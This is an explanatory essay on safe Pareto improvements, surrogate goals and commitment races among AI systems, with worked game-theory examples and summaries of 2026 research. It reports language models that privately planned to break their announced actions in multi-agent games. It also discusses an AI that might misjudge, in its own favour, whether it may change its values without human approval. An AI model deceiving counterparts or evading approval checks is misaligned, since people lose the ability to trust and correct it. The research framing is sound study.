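Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example that also allows payments between players. It is a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 points and the second player 0, whatever the first player does. The second player always does better by swerving, so by default nobody concedes, even though 8 is the highest total available. The remaining outcomes are:

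| | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Unless both tokens show daring, the second player concedes in the real game and the first hands over part of the 8 points. For example, the first player hands over 3 points if their token shows daring and the second player's shows swerving. If both tokens show daring, a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and otherwise has both players swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

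Each player does at least as well in every row, and the change of scale doesn't affect their incentives. In the symmetric equilibrium of both games, each player dares with probability 1/6. The agreement to stop just short of a crash did change their incentives, because it made one outcome less bad and left the others the same.

However, tokens can't help in ordinary Chicken. When one driver swerves and the other dares, the swerver gets −1 and the darer gets 0. Neither driver can do better without the other doing worse, so the token game must leave both payoffs unchanged. A change of scale that keeps −1 and 0 fixed keeps every other payoff fixed too, so a crash still gives each driver −10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove more generally that if a two-player game already has two or more different Pareto-optimal payoff pairs, no token game of this type can improve on it.

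Payments between the drivers don't change this, because any outcome without a crash already gives them their highest possible total, −1. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by adding an outsider who bets on the result, and proves that an improvement then exists in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

In ordinary Chicken, the drivers could play with tokens, with every loss reduced by 5 percent. If both tokens dare, both drivers actually swerve, lose half a point each, and pay the outsider 9 points each. Otherwise, the outsider pays the drivers a total of 0.05 points. In the symmetric equilibrium, both tokens dare once in 361 meetings. The outsider breaks even at that rate, so it will agree only if it thinks a clash is at least that likely. The drivers have the same reasons to avoid a clash as before, because all their losses shrink by the same proportion. Each still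 loses 9.5 points in a clash, but most of that loss is now a payment to the outsider instead of damage from a wreck.

In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their additions, especially payments between players, produced safe Pareto improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. They also show in their 2025 paper that if all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, an improvement exists whenever the default game could end in an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal, as ordinary Chicken can.

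### Why the order of commitments still matters

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement protects an agent against threats. An AI can design its successor to care about something the original AI doesn't, called a *surrogate goal*, so that opponents threaten the surrogate goal instead of what the original AI values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

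Suppose B demands 60 points from A and threatens to destroy something that A values at 100 points. B would lose 10 points by carrying out the threat. A gives in 70 percent of the time. A now creates a successor that also cares about a worthless statue and gives in just as often when B threatens the statue. B would lose only 9 points by destroying the statue.

| B threatens | A expects | B expects |
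|---|---|---|
| What A values | −72 | 39 |
| The statue | −42 | 39.3 |

B slightly prefers to threaten the statue, so A avoids the real damage. A can do this alone, whereas renegotiation works only if both sides have suitable programs. But A's successor must give in to threats against the statue as often as A gave in to equally credible threats against its real goal. If the successor gave in less often, B would go back to threatening A's real goal.

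The order of commitments matters here. Suppose A already knows that threats will target the statue when it decides how its successor should respond to them. A itself loses 42 points on average if the successor gives in 70 percent of the time, and nothing if the successor always refuses. A would therefore tell the successor to refuse, and B would foresee this and ignore the statue. If A instead creates the successor first and lets it choose how to respond, the successor decides as an agent that cares about the statue.

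For this reason, Oesterheld argues that an agent should adopt surrogate goals before deciding whether to make other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni considers this arguable because researchers have not settled which conditions surrogate goals need. If Oesterheld is right, an AI that hurries to lock in its demands may lose the chance to use a surrogate goal. Adopting the goal early is less risky than locking in a demand early, since it doesn't fix a demand that could clash with another agent's. But the AI still has to persuade others that its successor's concern for the statue is real.

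Expecting conflict to be mild can also make agents demand more. As the case of Friendly and Clippy showed, an opponent might refuse to take part for this reason. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that could reassure such an opponent. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its opponent had not taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its opponent would not take part.

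An AI can meet the first condition and break the second. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that its rival has locked in a demand for 60 percent, and a clash would cost each side 100 points. Locking in the same demand is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 6.7 percent, so the AI should wait. But if it expects renegotiation to raise the outcome of a clash to 0, the threshold rises to 20 percent, so it locks in 60 percent against every opponent. An opponent can't lower this demand by refusing to renegotiate, so the first condition holds. But if the rival has locked in 60 percent and doesn't renegotiate, both lose 100 points in a clash that the AI would have avoided if it had not expected renegotiation.

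DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to satisfy foreknowledge independence. If they do, merely expecting to use these methods later could cause trouble. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years. Knowing that the AI will have a surrogate goal, this person makes many decisions differently in the meantime. By the time the AI exists, those decisions may already have shaped its demands.

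The 2024 theorem assumes that both sides commit independently, which avoids some of these difficulties. In practice, an agent might announce its commitment first to influence the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues also point out that a first mover's willingness to renegotiate could reveal private information, such as its fear of a fight. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without simultaneous commitments, but this needs a more precise check. If improvements are harder to agree on once one side has moved, an agent that waits to learn more could lose the chance to secure them.

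An opponent may also look only at whether the agent uses these methods, and demand more from agents that do, because it fears that knowing more about the agent would make it exploitable. Such an opponent behaves like the updateless agents that ignore each other's demands. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation rules out such opponents, but real opponents may not satisfy it.

Showing that a method improves on an agent's default strategy also doesn't prove that the agent will use it. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. In the statue example, A does better with a surrogate goal than without one, but if B could not react, A would do even better by combining it with a successor that never gives in. An argument for the method has to explain why agents won't choose such alternatives. The 2024 theorem narrows the gap by allowing any original program,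 so an agent tempted by a third strategy can build renegotiation around that strategy too.

Even then, agents can disagree about which improvement to accept. In Chicken, the theorem's fallback gives each driver −1, and both would prefer an even split of −0.5. A driver who thinks the other will settle for −1 may hold out for 0 instead, and if both hold out, both get −1. This is the same contest as the original, except that the worst outcome is now −1 instead of −10.

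## When AI systems should bind themselves, and who decides

Renegotiation can make a clash in Chicken less damaging, but only for agents that have not already made a commitment that rules out renegotiating. An AI system's developers choose its training and rules, and they may make such a commitment for it before anyone understands the harm it could cause.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. The paper counts any attempt to settle a dispute over resources as bargaining, including algorithmic trading, lawsuits and diplomacy between national AI projects. Developers could bind such an AI to a policy early, keep it updateful while it learns, or let it choose its commitments after longer reflection.

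### Binding early or learning first

An AI that binds itself early can gain when opponents foresee its policy and give way. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a reason to bind early that doesn't depend on anyone giving way. Some deals appeal to both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the parties have to sign before they have had time to reflect. Suppose two AI projects each have an even chance of winning all 100 units of a resource, and each values an amount at its square root because the first units matter most. Without a deal, each expects a value of ½ × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each gets √50, or about 7.1. Once one project has won, sharing would cut its value from 10 to about 7.1, so it no longer wants the deal.

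Such a deal binds neither side unless both sign, so it can't produce the clash that results when two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 percent, but it can still be a mistake. Many people would rather put off lasting agreements until they have reflected on their values and can see more clearly what the world will be like after a possible *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid AI progress. Forethought describes an alternative in which society prepares for early deals, with AI tools for arbitration and institutions committed to honouring them.

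Developers who keep a system updateful while it learns give up some influence over its opponents, but they can find out what kind of opponents it faces. Suppose they think either 2 percent or 12 percent of opponents in Chicken are unresponsive, and consider the two equally likely. A system that commits to daring at once loses 0.7 points on average, and one that always best-responds loses 1. A system that first learns the true figure, and commits only if it is 2 percent, loses 0.2 points half the time and 1 point the other half, or 0.6 on average. If the opponent commits while the system is learning, the system yields and loses 1 point, so committing at once is better only if the chance of this is above 25 percent.

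If the higher figure were 20 percent instead of 12, a system that committed at once would lose 1.1 points on average, while one that learned first would lose at most 1 on average, so the developers should wait, however fast their rivals are. What the system learns by waiting doesn't weaken it, because it doesn't reveal what any particular opponent has chosen.

### Leaving the question to the AI

Developers could also let the AI decide about commitments later. On this view, an AI capable enough to make dangerous commitments will also understand bargaining better than any human, so people should concentrate on giving it the right goals. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligent agents will not race at all, and Lee thought they could easily solve the problem.

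DiGiovanni accepts that people can safely leave some of these questions to later systems, but fewer than this argument suggests. An AI can excel at problems it solves alone, and at problems where everyone wants the same outcome, and still be bad at commitment races, which are subtle and unlike most of what it has practised. DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. This is an informal impression of existing models, and we can't infer from it how well later ones will reason.

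People may also make bad decisions before any capable AI can influence them. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who trains an AI to insist on a fair split, with no other safeguard. The AI inherits a policy that fails against opponents with a different idea of fairness. Researchers who understand the problem can at least warn against such choices.

If no single decision theory is the right one, even an AI that does what its developers want may take a gamble that is reasonable by its own standards but reckless by theirs. At a minimum, DiGiovanni suggests instructing AIs to be cautious about difficult questions of this kind when they feel pressed to decide without consulting humans. Those humans would also need to understand the questions. DiGiovanni also suggests that developers who can only partly shape an AI's goals and priors might still be able to make dangerous commitments less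 attractive to it.

Soto doubted that greater capability would solve the problem, because both sides improve together, as when an AI plays Go against a copy of itself. He argued that a newly built AI that knows only as much game theory as people do today would see a few commitments as clearly good and a few as clearly bad, and would have to judge the rest without thinking too much. A superintelligence would know far more, but the value of its commitments would depend on how other superintelligences think, and they would have become more complicated too.

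People may still be able to help. Soto suggested that if they saw a new AI about to make a naive commitment because of a race, they could teach it things they are already fairly sure are safe to learn, such as safe Pareto improvements. But they would need to notice in time, and an AI in a race has a reason to commit quickly.

The optimists are mostly talking about mature systems, while DiGiovanni is talking about the first systems able to bind themselves or their successors. Both could be right, because mature systems might handle commitments well if they were free to choose, but still inherit the commitments of cruder systems.

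### What an AI would need to settle first

A cautious developer might tell an AI to become wiser before it does anything irreversible in an unfamiliar area. In June 2025 DiGiovanni asked what kind of wisdom this would take, and imagined two copies of an AI discussing how to handle acausal bargaining. The AI has mastered every skill on which it can get objective feedback. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions as it does. It defends the principles behind this estimate only by saying that they have worked before, and the other objects that those principles define what counts as working. They consider asking copies of themselves to reflect on the problem, but they are already copies doing that. They then decide to consult an idealised version of their developers' views, but realise they don't know what idealising means.

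DiGiovanni's term *wisdom concept* covers any concept that meets two conditions. People's views on it affect which decisions count as catastrophic mistakes, and no clear objective test can show which view is correct. Several of these concepts bear directly on bargaining:

- **Priors.** If an AI ignores evidence about its opponents for fear of being exploited, its starting beliefs about them matter much more, because nothing corrects them.
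- **Unawareness.** An AI must decide how much to allow for possibilities it has never conceived of.
- **What a computation would have done.** An agent that renegotiates must bargain as it would have if the other side had refused to renegotiate. Philosophers and computer scientists have no settled account of how to work out such facts.

An AI can't avoid these questions just by committing to do only what the wisest version of itself would have wanted, because it still has to define "wisest". Suppose its definition includes its present principles for setting priors, and it later decides that an agent shouldn't reason with priors at all. Its commitment would still bind it to those principles. DiGiovanni therefore favours a broader kind of open-mindedness that accepts any revision a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, but grants that nobody has a good specification of it.

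DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that people must answer all these questions themselves. But the first AIs that people rely on need suitable starting attitudes towards the questions, because those attitudes will shape what the AIs' successors decide. An AI could do well on every objective test without having such attitudes. An AI with impatient rivals needs to know the minimum it must settle before it locks anything in. DiGiovanni lists as open problems what that minimum is and how to tell when an AI has reached it.

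### Whether competition favours updateful agents

If neither developers nor AIs choose well, competition might determine which agents survive. Soto compared freezing a prior to a risky bet, because the agent stakes its results on beliefs that it will no longer revise. Suppose a bettor has a 60 percent chance of doubling whatever she stakes and otherwise loses it. If she stakes everything ten times, she ends up with about six times her starting money on average, but has a 99.4 percent chance of losing everything. The *Kelly criterion*, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, tells her to stake 20 percent each time. With six wins and four losses, she ends up about 22 percent ahead. Soto thought that updateful agents might survive longer for the same reason, since they don't bet everything on their priors.

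He also gave the opposite argument, that other agents might exploit updateful ones until they had lost most of their resources. Chicken can illustrate both. Suppose an agent loses 5 percent of what it owns when it swerves against a darer and 50 percent in a crash, so that a crash still costs ten times as much. It plays 100 times, and every opponent is either a predictor or unresponsive. An agent that always best-responds keeps 0.6 percent of its resources, because all of its opponents dare. An agent committed to daring does as follows:

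| Share of opponents that are unresponsive | Committed agent keeps on average | Typical committed agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 12% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

When 8 percent of opponents are unresponsive, committed agents end up richer on average than agents that always give way, but only because a few lucky ones have hardly any crashes. The typical committed agent ends up poorer. When 5 percent are unresponsive, exploitation does more damage than crashes, and the committed agent usually ends up richer. The balance could also shift as committed agents prosper, because they are unresponsive to one another and each has more crashes as more of them succeed.

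An intermediate policy does better here than either extreme. Suppose that each driver loses 2.5 percent when both swerve, half the loss from swerving against a darer. Consider an agent that always swerves when the other driver does, and swerves just under 95 percent of the time against a darer, as in the proposals for fair demands. When 8 percent of opponents are unresponsive, this agent typically keeps about 6 percent of its resources. Predictors swerve against it, so it loses only 2.5 percent each time it meets one, and it seldom crashes into the unresponsive opponents. Competition could therefore favour agents that commit, but not agents that commit to daring whatever happens.

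Soto did not claim to know which effect would be stronger, and thought the answer might differ between the training of a single AI, contests among AIs on Earth, and contests between civilisations in space. He also thought an AI's decision theory might depend mostly on accidents of its training and history. Training may teach an AI rules of thumb that happen to extend to one decision theory or another, even if no task tested its attitude to commitment. If so, developers may be shaping that attitude without knowing it.

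### How developers could close off better options

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda is mainly about this danger. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but that the stakes justify making this more likely. The agenda covers two ways developers or early AIs could prevent the use of these improvements. They might leave the AIs able to use one but without a reason to agree to it, or they might make it impossible for an AI to use one.

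An AI might lose its reason to agree to a safe Pareto improvement if it expects to do better without one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* lists obstacles including the risk of higher demands, disputes over which improvement to use, and the wish to look aggressive. A developer could strengthen that wish by training its AI to appear tough in negotiations, even if the developer had never heard of safe Pareto improvements.

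DiGiovanni gives a hypothetical example of an AI that can no longer use an improvement. Its developers want to keep it from drifting away from the values they gave it, so they forbid it to change its values without human approval. Then a war between AIs wipes out humanity, and the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve one. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for a surrogate goal when the AI has no way of checking with humans, and thinks this would add very little risk.

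The exception would rely on the AI itself to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether humans are really out of reach, and an AI with bad goals would have a reason to judge both in its own favour. The exception might also come too late if Oesterheld is right that an agent should adopt surrogate goals before it makes other bargaining commitments, since an AI that has lost its overseers in a war has probably made some already. Developers could avoid both problems by deciding whether their AI should have a surrogate goal while they are still in contact with it. They would then have to act earlier than they would under a rule that merely keeps the option open.

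DiGiovanni asks less of AI companies than this, because avoiding a lock-out is less controversial than adopting an untested method. The Center plans to collect scenarios, turn them into a short checklist of risk factors for developers and AIs, and propose simple measures such as adding good explanations of safe Pareto improvements to training data. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the checklist may not help if most of the risk comes from broad race dynamics. Pushing AIs to avoid premature commitments could also backfire, for example by making them too slow to commit to safe Pareto improvements.

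### Tests of language models

Experiments on today's language models can show whether they keep commitments, how they respond to other agents' commitments, and whether developers can give them new commitments. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in six games over ten rounds, in groups of identical models and in mixed groups. In each round, a model privately wrote down what it intended to do, announced an action to the others, and then acted. This let the researchers tell planned deception from a change of mind.

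When models broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 percent of the breaks were already in the model's private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that models from different companies mean the same thing by an announcement.

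This is a warning about the first step in a commitment race, in which one agent makes its position known and expects the other to respond. Announcing that it will dare does not commit a model to daring, and a model that believes such announcements will swerve for opponents who are bluffing. But the experiment did not give models a way to bind themselves, so it can't show how they would use one.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested promises in six one-shot games. The researchers used each game's payoffs to work out when breaking a promise would be profitable, then measured how often models did so. They assigned the promises instead of letting the models write them. They expect that models would probably break their own promises too if they break assigned ones, but a model might reasonably feel less bound by a promise it didn't choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts that describe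 the other party's commitment in different ways. In some, the other party sends a message about its intentions or has a reputation for keeping its word. In others, it has signed a binding contract with independent verification and damages for breach. A model that understands commitment should respond more strongly to the contract than to the message.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob wants his AI agent to react exactly the same way if she threatens to burn $100 instead, so that she can use that threat, which would not harm him if carried out. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn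 money, and the model could give in or refuse.

They compared four methods. The first was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was to *fine-tune* the model (train it further on examples) to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the ordinary ones. The third used three separate prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and one to answer the translated version. The fourth was the same as the third, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

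Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both far better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged when it detects no threat to burn money. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt had strong unwanted effects in some tests and for some models.

The three-step method works because the deciding model's prompt doesn't reveal that the real threat is harmless to Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues feared that a model with this information would be less likely to give in, which would give Alice less reason to threaten the money. A more capable agent could discover the translation by examining its own software, and then start refusing. The fine-tuning experiments also used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The results therefore show that developers can build this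 behaviour into a language model, but not that it would survive in an AI that reflects on its own commitments.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on bargaining games, including a demand game over 100 tokens, Chicken, and a version of Chicken with a larger penalty for crashing. Because players choose simultaneously, the tests can show how models handle a possible clash, but not whether a model would lock in a demand before finding out what its opponent had done.

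DiGiovanni plans tests that come closer to that decision. They would check whether models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether models fail to gather relevant information before a high-stakes commitment despite having the time and tools. The tests would begin with conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then use more elaborate simulated environments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a guide to running the tests and a rough account of which failures are unambiguously bad.

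The plan concentrates on clear mistakes because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects. Outside experts at a February 2026 workshop had also urged the Center on Long-Term Risk to look for unambiguously bad behaviour. DiGiovanni thinks such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much they will reveal about later systems. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center has published a brief report on its first tests, but a staff shortage is limiting the work.
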